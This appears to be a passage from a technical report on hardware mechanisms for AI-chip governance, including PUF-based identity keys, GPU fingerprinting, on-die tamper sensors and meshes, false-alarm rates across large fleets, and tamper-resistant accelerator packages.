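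Repetition wastes cells because it protects each bit separately, whereas BCH codes, a standard family in digital communications, protect a whole block together. One BCH code turns 131 secret bits into 255 and corrects up to 18 errors in the 255. If five-fold repetition first reduces the error rate to 0.86%, a block has about two errors on average, and more than 18 are extremely rare.

| Code, at 10% bit errors | SRAM cells | Chance of a wrong key |
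|---|---|---|
| Five-fold repetition | 640 | 67% |
| Fifteen-fold repetition | 1,920 | 0.4% |
| 57-fold repetition | 7,296 | About 1 in a trillion |
| Five-fold repetition, then BCH | 1,275 | About 2 in a trillion |

The combined code is about as reliable as 57-fold repetition but uses less than a fifth as many cells. Synopsys claims an average failure rate below one in a trillion for its product.

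Errors on real chips may cluster, however. *DUFT* (2026), a proposal for authenticating devices with SRAM PUFs, reports how many errors fell in each block over repeated readings. A code chosen from the average error rate would have corrected far too few errors, so *DUFT* uses one chosen from the measured spread. An accelerator company would need the same measurements from its own chips.

#### The cost of biased cells

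Wang and colleagues found that 62.7% of the cells on the boards they tested started as 1. They estimate that each cell carried about 0.65 bits of min-entropy, which measures how hard a value is to guess for an attacker who picks the most likely one. A cell equally likely to start as 0 or 1 would carry one bit.

Bias weakens the key further once the helper data is public. In the five-cell example, the helper data left two possible readings, 01101 and 10010. If cells favour 1, 01101 is the better guess because it has more 1s. Longer repetition makes the key more reliable, but it also makes this kind of guess more accurate. With a 62.7% bias, an attacker would get each secret bit right 73% of the time under five-fold repetition and 85% under fifteen-fold. Under the fifteen-fold code, the chance of guessing all 128 bits on the first attempt would be about one in two billion, compared with one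 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a random key.

The chip can remove the bias by taking cells in pairs at enrolment, discarding pairs that read 00 or 11, and keeping the first bit of the rest. If the cells are independent and equally biased, a pair is as likely to read 01 as 10, whatever the bias. But this leaves only about 234 balanced bits per 1,000 cells, so the combined code above would need about 5,450 cells instead of 1,275. That is still less than 700 bytes of SRAM, a negligible amount on an accelerator.

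Showing how much secrecy remains after error correction is the harder problem. Li and Merchant cite only four studies that measured this, or what the helper data leaked. Before trusting a chip's key, an auditor would want the remaining secrecy measured on many samples of that chip.

### What each kind demands of the factory

An SRAM PUF uses ordinary memory, so it doesn't need a special manufacturing process. Synopsys advertises it as working at any foundry and node, and says customers have deployed it in hundreds of millions of devices. Designers still have to measure the cells on each new node.

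A ring-oscillator PUF also uses standard gates. The designer places pairs of identical loops on the die, like the loops that generate nonces in the embedded off-switch. Manufacturing variation makes one loop in each pair slightly faster, and a counter detects which one. The wiring of the two loops must match closely, or the layout would tend to make the same loop faster on every chip. The designer therefore controls the placement by hand, but the foundry adds no new steps.

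A PUF can be built from NAND gates, which are among the most common cells in any library. *ISSCC*, a trade report on a 2020 conference paper, describes a 28 nm PUF in which each bit compares the switching voltages of two NAND gates. Its designers estimate the chance of a wrong 256-bit key at 1.41 × 10⁻⁶⁴ in the worst conditions, after 15 simulated years of ageing. Errors this rare can't be observed, so the estimate depends on the model of the gates being right.

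| Demand on the factory | Kinds of PUF | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cells and memories | SRAM, ring oscillator | Transistor strength and speed |
| A hard macro or special layout | Antifuse, via, custom cell arrays | Which oxide breaks down first, whether a small contact forms, or mismatch in a purpose-built cell |
| Added materials or assembly steps | Coating, enclosure, MRAM and RRAM | Electrical properties of the added material |

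Antifuse PUFs are in the second row because they need a high voltage. After manufacture, the chip stresses two identical transistors until the insulating oxide in one of them breaks down. Which one fails first is random, but the damage is permanent, so the bit is very stable. Via PUFs use vertical contacts between metal layers, called vias, that are drawn so small that some connect and others don't. A layout designed to make some contacts fail is likely to need an exception to the foundry's design rules. Custom cells can also conflict with those rules. Kudva and colleagues note that several earlier methods of finding unstable cells fit poorly with the strict layout rules of advanced nodes.

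Only the PUFs in the third row need something that a logic process lacks. A coating PUF covers the die with a material containing random particles and measures their effect on sensors underneath. An enclosure PUF takes similar measurements of a wrapping around the chip or board. With either kind, an intruder has to disturb the material that produces the key.

Li and Merchant instead classify PUFs by whether they can run on existing hardware. They exclude ring oscillators, which need no new foundry process but must be designed into the chip. This exclusion matters little for a new accelerator, but it leaves mainly SRAM, DRAM and timing effects for accelerators already in data centres, and only if the vendor's firmware can access them.

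### Fitting a PUF into a large accelerator

Large chips normally test their memories at start-up by writing patterns into them and reading them back. Those writes overwrite the start-up values, so the root of trust has to read its PUF cells before the test begins. The cleaner solution is to give the PUF a small, separate block of SRAM that the general test skips. If this block has its own power switch, the root of trust can turn it off and on to read the start-up values again without restarting the whole accelerator.

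A separate supply also helps because start-up values depend strongly on how quickly the voltage rises, according to experiments that Li and Merchant review. An accelerator's owner controls the board's power and could vary that rate. SRAM also keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off, so an owner might fill the cells with known values and interrupt the power just long enough to disturb the next reading. To prevent this, the block needs to control its own voltage, stay off for a fixed minimum time, and stop ordinary software from writing to the cells.

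Temperature variation looks manageable. An accelerator may start cold after maintenance or hot after a crash under full load, but temperature had little effect in the tests at 16 to 7 nm, and the NAND-gate design is rated for −40°C to 150°C.

Cells can also become less reliable with age, because holding a bit slowly weakens the transistor that is switched on. If a cell keeps holding its start-up value, the transistor that produced that value weakens, and the cell becomes more likely to start up with the opposite value. In an earlier accelerated test at 65 nm, errors rose from 5.3% to 7.2% over the equivalent of two years, faster than on the boards at room temperature. Wang and colleagues conclude that accelerated tests exaggerate the problem. That may be true of small devices at room temperature, but an accelerator that runs hot for years could age more like the accelerated samples. Error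 rates in both cases were still below the 10% in the worked example. The chip can also write the opposite values into the cells after reading them, so that ageing reinforces their start-up values.

Enrolment fits into the final test, when vendors already burn identities into fuses. It adds a few power cycles and requires storage for the helper data. With the combined code and paired cells, each chip would need to store about 4,000 bits, or about 2.4% of the N3P memory macro that eMemory offers. Kudva and colleagues also keep helper data in on-chip fuses. A design with a PUF therefore still needs non-volatile memory, but the contents of that memory no longer have to be secret.

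The chip can keep the private key inside and give the tester only the matching public key, which the vendor records and signs. This fails if a test mode lets the factory read the PUF cells directly, because anyone with the enrolment pattern could combine it with the public helper data to compute the private key. Auditors would need to confirm that no such mode exists, or that the factory permanently disabled it before enrolment.

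### What a PUF protects and what remains exposed

A PUF protects the key only while the accelerator is off. Once the accelerator starts, the key is held in ordinary volatile memory for the signing circuits to use. Bellemare warns that it is then as vulnerable to side-channel attacks as any other key. The signing circuits therefore need other protections, such as splitting the key into random shares and repeating calculations to catch injected faults.

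Attackers can also target the procedure that rebuilds the key, because it handles secret bits every time the chip starts. Li and Merchant add that an attacker who controls low-level software might read the PUF repeatedly, change its voltage or timing, or tamper with the helper data. On an accelerator, only the root of trust should have access to the PUF.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to read the PUF itself. Kudva and colleagues describe PUF identities as undetectable by optical probing because creating one leaves no physical change comparable to a blown fuse. But Moore, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, mentions reports that researchers have cloned SRAM PUFs with a scanning electron microscope. Antifuse PUFs are more obviously vulnerable because their broken oxide remains when the power is off. Electron microscopy has shown which transistor of each pair broke down. Bellemare reports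 that attackers could reconstruct the key from such images with very high accuracy, so antifuse PUFs lose much of their advantage over stored keys.

The cloning reports led Eric Hunt-Schroeder, an engineer at the chip company Marvell, to design a PUF that can destroy itself. A high voltage speeds up the breakdown of its transistors until they short-circuit, leaving no pattern to read. *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction* presents results from test chips made in several processes, including GlobalFoundries' 12 nm. The circuit could permanently retire an accelerator's identity, but something has to detect an attack and supply the voltage in time.

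In *Part II*, the technical volume on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) list 25 requirements for a full governance system. Of these, a PUF contributes most directly to confidential storage, which prevents an attacker from forging claims with a stolen key. It does not ensure that a licence check stops the chip. An attacker can cut the wire between the check and the throttle without touching the PUF, and the accelerator will still prove its identity correctly while running without a licence. A genuine key also does not show that the foundry built the circuits the auditors approved.

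### Fingerprinting GPUs without new hardware

An SRAM PUF produces only one key or a few, so researchers call it a weak PUF. "Weak" refers to the number of answers it can give, not to its security. A strong PUF accepts a huge number of challenges and gives a different answer to each, so a verifier can recognise a chip without any stored or derived key. But attackers have often trained machine-learning models to predict the answers, and Bellemare finds that nobody has yet shown a strong PUF to be secure.

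Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, built something close to a strong PUF from unmodified Nvidia H200 accelerators. They wanted to verify a chip's location by timing its replies, without relying on a key that its owner might extract. In their program, the GPU's processor cores race to add one to a shared counter. The number each core reads back depends on the order in which the cores reach the counter, and small hardware differences affect that order. A seed from the verifier sets which threads take part and how long each waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint.

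They rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times per seed on each GPU, using two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they put eight runs in a register and matched the other two against it. Matching a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 98.5%. In another test on eight GPUs, 16 seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

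Twenty-four GPUs form 276 pairs, while 100,000 would form about five billion. A state with a large stock could hide one chip and leave behind the chip with the most similar fingerprint as a decoy. Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip as the number of chips grows. They also haven't established whether fingerprints survive a power cycle, transport or a change of temperature, all of which an exported accelerator will go through.

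*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) offers some evidence on the stability of another kind of fingerprint, based on how long each core of a GPU takes to reach different parts of memory. On one RTX 5090 at full load for six hours, the typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, and the map of delays hardly changed. Alpay and Alpay also told two chips apart with a perfect score, but this is less informative because one was an RTX 5090 and the other an RTX PRO 6000, which has more cores. They rely on earlier work for the claim that chips of the same model differ. A dishonest owner could also record a fixed map once and replay it from another machine, which Tee and Happel use fresh seeds to prevent.

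The H200 program's long run time is a serious obstacle to using it for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while moving a chip 1,000 km further from the verifier adds only about ten milliseconds to the round trip through optical fibre, or 0.3% of the run time. An owner who made the program 1% faster, by overclocking the chip or improving the code, could hide a move of nearly 3,000 km. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem and suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, with some held back so that owners can't prepare for them. A much shorter program would also help, if it could still tell chips apart.

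The method needs no new silicon, but the verifier needs time with every chip before the owner can interfere. To use one fresh seed a day for five years, a verifier would have to register 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed, that would occupy each accelerator for almost 12 hours. For accelerators already in use, inspectors would have to be present during registration, because otherwise the owner could register one chip under another's identity.

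## Tamper sensors and metal meshes on the die

A sensor on the die can detect a physical attack and trigger a response, such as stopping the chip, cancelling its remaining allowance or erasing a key. Designers can build some sensors from ordinary logic, but others take up a layer of the chip's wiring or require extra manufacturing steps.

### Timing monitors made from standard cells

Most cheap fault attacks disrupt a chip's timing. If an attacker shortens a clock cycle or lowers the voltage, which slows the gates, signals may arrive after the next clock edge and a register may store the wrong value. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) describes a monitor for such attacks that uses only standard cells.

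The monitor sends each clock pulse into a delay line, a chain of gates that delays a signal by a known time. At start-up, it tunes this delay to the length of a normal pulse, then sets the earliest and latest acceptable times for a pulse to end. If a pulse ends outside this window, the monitor raises an alert in the same cycle.

A voltage drop also triggers the monitor, even if the clock is perfect. The drop slows the gates in the delay line but not the clock, so the pulse appears to end too early. If an attacker slowed the clock and the gates together, the signals would still arrive in time and there would be no fault.

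One monitor checks only the high half of each clock cycle, so it misses three of the 12 basic ways to distort a clock. A second monitor for the low half catches those three. The table gives results from 65 nm test chips.

| Disturbance | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clock glitches of 12 kinds | 0.5 ns wide, on a 250 MHz clock | All detected with a window of 0.4 ns or less; eight kinds missed at 0.5 ns or more |
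| Voltage glitch | 120 mV for 9 ns | Detected |
| Radio interference on the supply | 60 mV swing at 10 MHz | Detected |
| Fast heating | 25°C to 122°C, at 1,200°C per minute | Detected |
| Fast cooling | 25°C to −11°C, at 600°C per minute | Detected |
| Slow warming | −40°C to 125°C, at 2°C per minute | No alert, as intended |

The clock tests used 100 trials per setting, so a monitor that missed nothing at a setting could still have a true miss rate as high as 3% there. A guide for chip researchers, *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)*, recommends testing a sensor across the whole range of attack settings, or against an attacker who knows the design and tries to evade it. An owner with spare accelerators could search for a glitch that stays inside the window but still causes a fault.

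The monitor may miss slow changes. It keeps retuning its delay line so that ageing and ordinary temperature changes don't set it off. If an owner lowered the voltage gradually, the monitor might keep adjusting until the logic failed. He et al. don't report testing this, so a designer should probably add fixed limits on voltage and temperature.

A version of the monitor laid out for a 28 nm process measures 459 square micrometres, so a thousand copies would cover about 0.06% of an H100's 814 mm² die. On the 65 nm chips, each monitor used at most about one milliwatt, or about a watt for a thousand. He and colleagues also wrote software that generates the circuit from a foundry's cell library, so it needs only standard logic and designers can move it between nodes.

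Accelerators would need a tighter window than the test chips. At 1.41 GHz, the clock is high for only about 0.35 ns, so a window of 0.4 ns would be longer than the pulse. A tighter window catches smaller glitches but leaves less room for normal variation, such as the dips in supply voltage that can occur when thousands of an accelerator's arithmetic units start at once. Nobody has published results for the monitor under those conditions.

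The monitor also isn't designed to catch a laser that flips a single stored bit. For that, He and colleagues cite separate laser sensors that add 20% to 28% to the area of the encryption circuit they protect, and a version made from standard inverters that adds as little as 3% on an advanced node. They consider such sensors sufficient against most laser attacks, partly because the equipment is expensive, though expense is less of an obstacle for a state.

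Ring oscillators, the loops of gates used to generate nonces and PUF keys, can also detect disturbances, because their speed changes with voltage and temperature. *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) reviews a design that routes oscillators across most of a chip. An electromagnetic pulse changes the delay around the loop, and a circuit detects the change by tracking the oscillator's phase. Another group used oscillators at several places on a chip to locate the source of a fault. Knowing the location could help distinguish an attack on one circuit from a disturbance in the building's power supply, which would affect the whole die.

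### Sensing changes in the power network

Timing monitors are meant to detect an attack in progress. A second group of sensors measures the impedance of the power network to detect physical changes to the chip or its package. Impedance determines how far the voltage moves when the current changes at a given frequency. Adding, removing or moving a component changes it slightly.

*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) builds such a sensor from the digital circuits of an FPGA. One set of circuits switches on and off at a chosen frequency to load the power supply, while delay lines record how the voltage responds. Repeating this at many frequencies gives a profile, which a verifier compares with one recorded when the device was known to be intact.

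Their FPGA's packaging resembles an accelerator's, with three logic dies on a silicon interposer and high-bandwidth memory in the same package. From one die, 32 sensing blocks detected a small malicious circuit in an encryption unit on the next die, using a method that doesn't require the circuit to be active. They also detected an increase from 129 to 133 connections between two dies.

This second result is weaker evidence about tampering than it sounds, because Monfared and colleagues only reprogrammed the FPGA to use four more of the interposer's existing wires and didn't cut or probe anything. The method also can't reveal a malicious circuit that was already present when the verifier recorded the reference profile. They acknowledge that someone might be able to use the sensor to spy on the dies around it, so a data-centre owner would want strict limits on who could read its output.

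To check for false alarms, the researchers measured unchanged designs twice, and the difference stayed below the usual statistical threshold of 4.5. With ideal random noise, a single comparison would exceed that threshold about seven times in a million. If 100,000 accelerators each made one comparison an hour, there would be about 16 false alarms a day. A working system would need a higher threshold or repeated measurements, which might make it less sensitive to small changes.

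### The active mesh

An active mesh covers sensitive circuits with wires in the top metal layers. A generator sends a changing pattern of 0s and 1s along the wires, and a checker at the far end compares the received pattern with the expected one. A cut wire or a short between two wires corrupts the pattern and sets off an alarm.

The pattern has to change because an attacker could imitate a constant signal by connecting the far end of a cut wire to the power supply. If the bits are random, a wire stuck at one value has a 50% chance of matching each bit, so it will pass 20 tests in a row only about once in a million attempts. An attacker could also record a short repeating pattern and play it back. *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (Miki, Nagata and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier mesh that encrypts its signals, which would make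 such a replay harder.

An attacker can use a focused ion beam to get through a simple mesh without interrupting the pattern. The attacker deposits a metal bridge between two points on a wire, then removes the section between them to reach the circuits below. *Defense-in-Depth* calls a simple top-layer mesh very vulnerable to this attack. The attacker can also disable the generator, the checker or the wire that carries the alarm. One defence is for the licence check to require a constantly changing "all clear" signal from the mesh, so that cutting the alarm wire would stop the chip.

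Some designs measure the mesh's electrical properties, such as capacitance or delay, which would change if an attacker bridged part of it. These properties also vary from chip to chip, so a designer has to allow for that variation or calibrate each chip, and too narrow a tolerance will produce false alarms.

#### Competition for the top layers

According to *Defense-in-Depth*, a mesh typically takes up a whole routing layer, which is too expensive for cheap chips with few layers. The price of an extra layer matters less on an accelerator, which may sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The bigger problem is that an accelerator needs its top layers to deliver power.

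Current enters the die through thousands of small solder bumps, and thick wires in the top layers spread it out. An accelerator that draws 700 watts at 0.8 volts takes 875 amperes, far more than a smart card. If a mesh forced designers to narrow the power wires and added ten millionths of an ohm to the path, the chip would lose about 9 millivolts and waste nearly 8 watts as heat. The mesh also needs an opening at every bump it surrounds, and designers have to reroute signals that used the same layer.

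A small mesh over the root of trust is more practical. A mesh of one square millimetre would cover about 0.1% of an H100's die. It could protect a central licence check, but not the scattered blocks of an embedded off-switch.

Even a complete mesh would protect the side of an accelerator die that is already harder to reach. Accelerators are flip-chips, so the die lies face down, with its wiring towards the interposer and its back towards the cooler. To reach the mesh, an attacker would have to lift the die, breaking its power and memory connections, and then restore them all to get a working chip.

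### The exposed back of the silicon

Only bare silicon separates the back of an ordinary flip-chip die from its transistors, so an attacker working from the back can bypass a mesh on the front. Mosavirik and Tajik's *BackMon* points out that many optical attacks now require only removing the heat sink, not grinding the silicon. It also reports that no published defence for the back of a chip is commercially available.

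*BackMon* uses the chip's power network to detect when the cooler is removed. A heat sink usually has no electrical connection to the chip, but it affects the electromagnetic fields around the power wiring, so removing it changes the network's impedance. Mosavirik and Tajik removed the cooling parts from a 16 nm AMD chip one at a time, at several temperatures, and report that their on-chip sensor could detect the changes.

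The method needs no new silicon on an FPGA, and could be built from ordinary logic on a new accelerator. But it works only when the chip has power, and it needs stored reference profiles for different temperatures. Data-centre technicians also remove coolers for legitimate repairs, and a new cooler that fits slightly differently might set off the alarm. If the authority allowed the owner to record a new reference after each repair, the owner could alter the chip and then record the altered version as the reference.

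#### A monitored wire on the back

Miki and colleagues protect the back of the chip with a single copper wire that winds across the whole surface. A detector on the front sends a small current through the wire. If someone cuts or grinds through it, the current stops, the voltage at the detector rises, and a one-bit memory cell flips to record the alarm. The detector needs only three transistors and the memory cell. A second wire beside the first, held at a high voltage, helps detect attempts to bridge a gap, because a bridge that touches both wires also raises the voltage at the detector.

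The copper also blocks infrared light, but a laser could pass through the 10-micrometre gaps between the 15-micrometre-wide wires, so designers have to place the most important circuits directly under the copper.

This protection needs additional manufacturing steps. The factory thins the wafer from more than 300 micrometres to 40, etches trenches into the back, drills holes through to the front, and fills both with copper. Miki and colleagues say that these steps don't raise the cost significantly, since they add only a little to an existing process for making connections through silicon. But their prototype was a 130 nm chip for small connected devices. An accelerator loses most of its heat through the back, and nobody has published tests of the design on a die that hot.

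The detector can't register a cut while the power is off. Miki and colleagues accept this because the attacks they consider require a running chip, and the detector would detect the broken wire at the next start. This reasoning doesn't cover circuit editing, because an attacker could cut the wire on an unpowered chip, change the licence circuit underneath, and repair the wire before switching the chip on again. The repair would have to carry the current without touching the second wire, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

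#### Moving the power supply to the back

On nodes with backside power delivery, the standard process already covers the back of the chip with metal, which obstructs optical attacks. Tech Design Forums' *Backside metal defends against IR drop and side-channel attacks* reports on research, including work at Kobe University, that used backside metal for power and ground. The metal reduced the voltage lost in the wiring and improved security.

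Backside power wires cover the transistors, but they don't detect an attack by themselves. A power network has many parallel paths, so a chip may keep working after an attacker cuts a few of them. Miki and colleagues note that solid or grid-shaped shields can also lose a section without triggering an alarm. To detect a cut, designers would have to add a monitored wire among the backside power wires, where it would compete for space on the back of the chip instead of the front. The copper design would also need changes, because factories thin these wafers so much that there may be no room for its trenches.

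Impedance sensors may be a better fit for these chips. An attacker who opened a hole in the backside metal would remove part of the network that the sensors measure. Moving power to the back also frees wiring space on the front, which could make room for a mesh there. Neither idea has a published test on a chip with backside power, and both would have to allow for heat. According to Electronics360, heat from the transistors has to pass through the backside metal, and bonding and thinning the wafers can introduce new defects.

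### False alarms across 100,000 chips

If the sensors on each accelerator gave one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have 100 false alarms a year, or one every three to four days. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could interfere with training in a cluster of thousands of chips, and Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives as a design goal.

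No published sensor has been shown to meet even this rate. A timing monitor on a 1.41 GHz chip makes about 4 × 10¹⁶ checks a year. If a chip has 1,000 monitors and any of them can raise the alarm, each check's chance of error must stay below about 2 × 10⁻²³. With ideal random noise, the window's limits would have to be about ten standard deviations from the normal pulse length. For limits of 50 picoseconds either way, the standard deviation could be no more than 5 picoseconds, including the effect of ordinary voltage dips. Real noise has rare extremes that this calculation leaves out, so a vendor would have to measure the rate on many chips over a long period.

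If each alarm permanently disabled a chip, the fleet would lose 0.1% of its accelerators a year. Ordinary hardware faults probably disable more than that, so the more serious objection is that false alarms may come in groups. A fault in a building's power supply could disturb 10,000 chips at once, and permanent disablement would destroy the whole cluster. The ISSCC guide warns that attackers may set off sensors deliberately to deny service. A saboteur who could disturb the power supply could then destroy a rival's accelerators.

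Most alarms would also be false. If an owner tampered with ten chips in a year and the sensors caught every case, only 9% of the fleet's 110 alarms would be real. Inspectors could manage 110 visits a year, but a single alarm would be poor grounds for accusing a state of cheating.

These errors do much less harm if the response is temporary. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes glitch detectors that cancel a chip's remaining allowance. After a false alarm, an honest owner gets a new licence and restarts the job from its last saved state. An attacker can also try again, but needs a new licence after each detected attempt. A chip that averages one random false alarm per 1,000 years has only about a one in ten trillion chance of having three in a given month, so an authority could stop issuing licences after the third alarm in a month and send an inspector. The inspector would still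 have to examine the chip, because a broken sensor might also trip repeatedly. This plan depends on an identity key, because the authority needs to know which chip each licence request comes from.

Licences and inspectors are less useful once an owner has openly left an agreement. Petrie and Aarne want tampering to permanently disable the accelerator in that case, before the owner can get past its controls. They suggest using many sensors, any of which can trigger this response, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one. But each extra sensor raises the number of false alarms.

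A compromise is to let any one sensor cancel the allowance, but to have the chip permanently disable itself only when two different kinds of sensor raise an alarm. If 1% of the false alarms in this example had a cause that triggered both kinds, the fleet would lose about one chip a year instead of 100. The two kinds should respond to different physical events. A timing monitor and a mesh would be a reasonable pair because a dip in voltage doesn't cut a wire, although the mesh's checker must also keep working through the dip. However, an attacker who stops either sensor from raising an alarm avoids permanent disablement and faces only the temporary response.

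## Tamper protection built into the chip package

Sensors on the die leave other parts of an accelerator exposed, such as the links between the logic and its memory, and most of these sensors stop working when the power is off. A protected package would put a single boundary around the logic die, the memory stacks and the links between them. Even without mains power, it would have to detect any attempt to break in and respond in a way that makes the attack useless.

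The memory needs to be inside the boundary because so much data passes between it and the logic. An H100 moves about 3 trillion bytes a second to and from its high-bandwidth memory. If the memory were outside, the chip would have to encrypt all that traffic to stop an attacker from reading or changing it. Petrie and Aarne allow about 75 operations per byte for encryption, or 2.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 11% of the H100's peak. With the memory inside, the largest flow crossing the boundary would be the 900 billion bytes a second that the H100 exchanges with other GPUs, and encrypting that would take about 3% of peak. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce both figures.

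### Certified modules as a precedent

Companies already sell computers in protective enclosures. Banks, for example, keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), which a US government standard, FIPS 140, grades at four levels. A Level 4 module must have a complete envelope that is very likely to detect a break-in from any direction, and it must immediately erase any unencrypted keys when it detects one. It must also protect itself when the voltage or temperature leaves its normal range. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines.

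In their 2019 paper *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues examined two certified products. One was IBM's 4765 module, which has a flexible plastic envelope printed with four layers of conductive tracks. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are at most 300 micrometres apart. Their layout differs on each device, so an attacker can't reuse a map of one envelope on another. Opaque resin makes the envelope hard to remove. A battery-powered circuit constantly measures the tracks and erases the keys if their resistance changes.

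HP's Atalla module is much simpler. Its two covers clamp together over the circuit board, and prying them apart opens several electrical contacts. The mesh inside the covers is a single loop with tracks one millimetre wide. HP still obtained both Level 3 and Level 4 certificates for the module, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could see between the two versions was that the Level 4 one also erases its keys at extreme temperatures. A Level 4 certificate therefore shows that a module detects intrusion and responds, but gives little indication of how fine a drill or probe must be to get through.

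Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the IBM and Private Machines devices now on sale, although researchers did break an older IBM module. In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, but that the cost per device was hard to estimate. For a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, that cost matters more than whether a state can open one enclosure.

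Manufacturers also keep the details of these enclosures secret, and some of the security may depend on that secrecy. Parties to a treaty would want to inspect the design before trusting it, so an enclosure used for governance would have to remain secure even after attackers had studied the design. Varying the layout from device to device would help, because publishing the method wouldn't reveal the layout of any particular package.

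The most important difference from an HSM is that a state that opens an accelerator may only want its computing power. Erasing the keys defeats a thief who opens an HSM to steal them, but an accelerator without keys can still multiply matrices unless its designer has made it need a key to run.

### Getting the heat out

An H100 draws 700 watts, and Nvidia's later B200 draws up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. Most of the resulting heat leaves through the back of the die, so the protective boundary has to go either between the die and the cooler or around both.

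Petrie and colleagues estimated how hot a chip would get if its heat had to pass through a copper enclosure two centimetres thick. The temperature difference across a layer is *qL*/*k*, where *q* is the heat flow per unit area, *L* is the thickness and *k* is the thermal conductivity. For an 820 mm² die producing 700 watts, *q* is about 850,000 watts per square metre. Copper's conductivity is 401 watts per metre per degree, so the difference is about 42°C. If the outside of the copper were at 20°C, the die would be at 62°C, which is acceptable for a processor.

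The estimate could be too high or too low. A wide block of copper would spread the heat sideways and reduce the temperature difference. But the calculation leaves out the thermal resistance at each joint, which would raise it, and few coolers could hold the outer surface at 20°C while removing 700 watts.

Solid copper also can't sense an intruder, so the boundary needs a sensing layer, which in IBM's module is plastic. Plastics conduct heat more than a thousand times less well than copper. For a plastic mesh a tenth of a millimetre thick with a conductivity of 0.3 W/m·K, the same formula gives a temperature difference of about 285°C, which would destroy the chip. To keep the difference below 10°C, the plastic would have to be less than four micrometres thick. Metal tracks in the layer would help, but a designer can't use an existing envelope as it is around an accelerator.

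The copper wire that Miki and colleagues set into the back of the silicon is better suited to this position, because copper and silicon both conduct heat well. But it protects only the die underneath, so the memory stacks and interposer would need their own sensors.

If the boundary also surrounds the cooler, the mesh no longer has to carry the heat, but the coolant has to cross the boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest running coolant pipes through the boundary, or sealing a loop of liquid inside and passing its heat to a second loop at the boundary. For air cooling, they suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. These solutions suit enclosures around a circuit board, server tray or rack, which are separate products from the chip package.

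The temperatures in an accelerator may also change the calibration of tamper sensors, according to Petrie and colleagues. An accelerator can warm by tens of degrees when a job starts, whereas IBM specifies the 4765 for surroundings between 10°C and 35°C.

#### Connections through the boundary

An accelerator needs far more connections to the outside than an HSM does. The 875 amperes that feed a 700-watt chip have to enter through the underside of the package, alongside thousands of signal connections, and a mesh there would have to leave room for both the power and signal connections. If the last stage of voltage conversion were inside the boundary, power could enter at 48 volts and about 15 amperes, but the converters would take up space and add heat.

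The package also contains parts from several suppliers, and an attacker might separate them and reassemble them without the protection. O'Gara and colleagues propose pairing, in which the logic, memory and other components check each other's identities and do not work in a new combination. They cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. Those workshops rebuilt boards, which is much easier than taking apart an advanced package, but they show that people will do this kind of work in bulk when AI chips are scarce.

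### An enclosure that acts as its own key

Immler and colleagues designed a cover that protects a circuit board without a battery. It works as a PUF, so its key comes from small manufacturing differences in the cover itself. They made it as a flexible printed circuit, which many factories can produce, so buyers wouldn't depend on one specialised supplier. Their test version is 140 mm square and contains a fine mesh of electrodes. The capacitance between the electrodes (how much charge they store at a given voltage) varies slightly from one cover to the next.

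The system works as follows:

1. In the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitances, derives a key from them, and stores helper data to correct later errors. It uses the key to encrypt the module's sensitive data, then discards it.
2. At each start, the circuit checks the mesh for broken wires and short circuits.
3. If it finds none, it measures the capacitances again and rebuilds the key with the helper data.
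4. The module uses the key to decrypt its data and to check that nobody has changed it.
5. The circuit then monitors the mesh for as long as the module is running, and triggers an alarm and erasure if someone breaks in.

Drilling through the cover while the power is off changes the capacitances, so the module can't rebuild its key at the next start. A battery-powered enclosure erases its key during the attack. The PUF design doesn't need to, because it stores no key while the power is off.

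| | Battery-powered sensing | Enclosure PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Attack while running | Response within about milliseconds | Similar, if active monitoring has started |
| Attack while off | Immediate response | Key fails at the next start |
| Shipping | Sensors stay on from the factory onwards | No power needed |
| Likely failure for an honest owner | A flat battery or a false alarm erases the keys | Damage or drift in the cover makes the key unreadable |

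The PUF's clearest advantage is easier shipping. Manufacturers have to switch on battery-powered sensors in the factory, and heat, cold and vibration in transit can then set off false alarms. Immler and colleagues report that companies typically send these modules by priority delivery, in insulated boxes with gel packs. That is practical for a few expensive modules but would be a serious burden for 100,000 accelerators. *FORTRESS* describes a later envelope of the same kind, also meant to avoid the limited life of a battery.

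The PUF is slower, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving the key might take seconds. That is too long to stop some attacks on a running chip, so the cover also needs the active monitoring in the fifth step. The key is also exposed while the chip uses it, as with a PUF on the die. They suggest laying out the enclosure so that an attacker would have to destroy the PUF before reaching the circuits that handle the key.

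#### How small a hole matters

Immler and colleagues aimed to detect holes at least 300 micrometres across, a figure that comes from a payment-industry requirement for tracks about 150 micrometres wide. When two layers of tracks overlap without gaps, a drill twice the width of a track is certain to cut one. If the gaps are as wide as the tracks, the drill has to be three times the width of a track.

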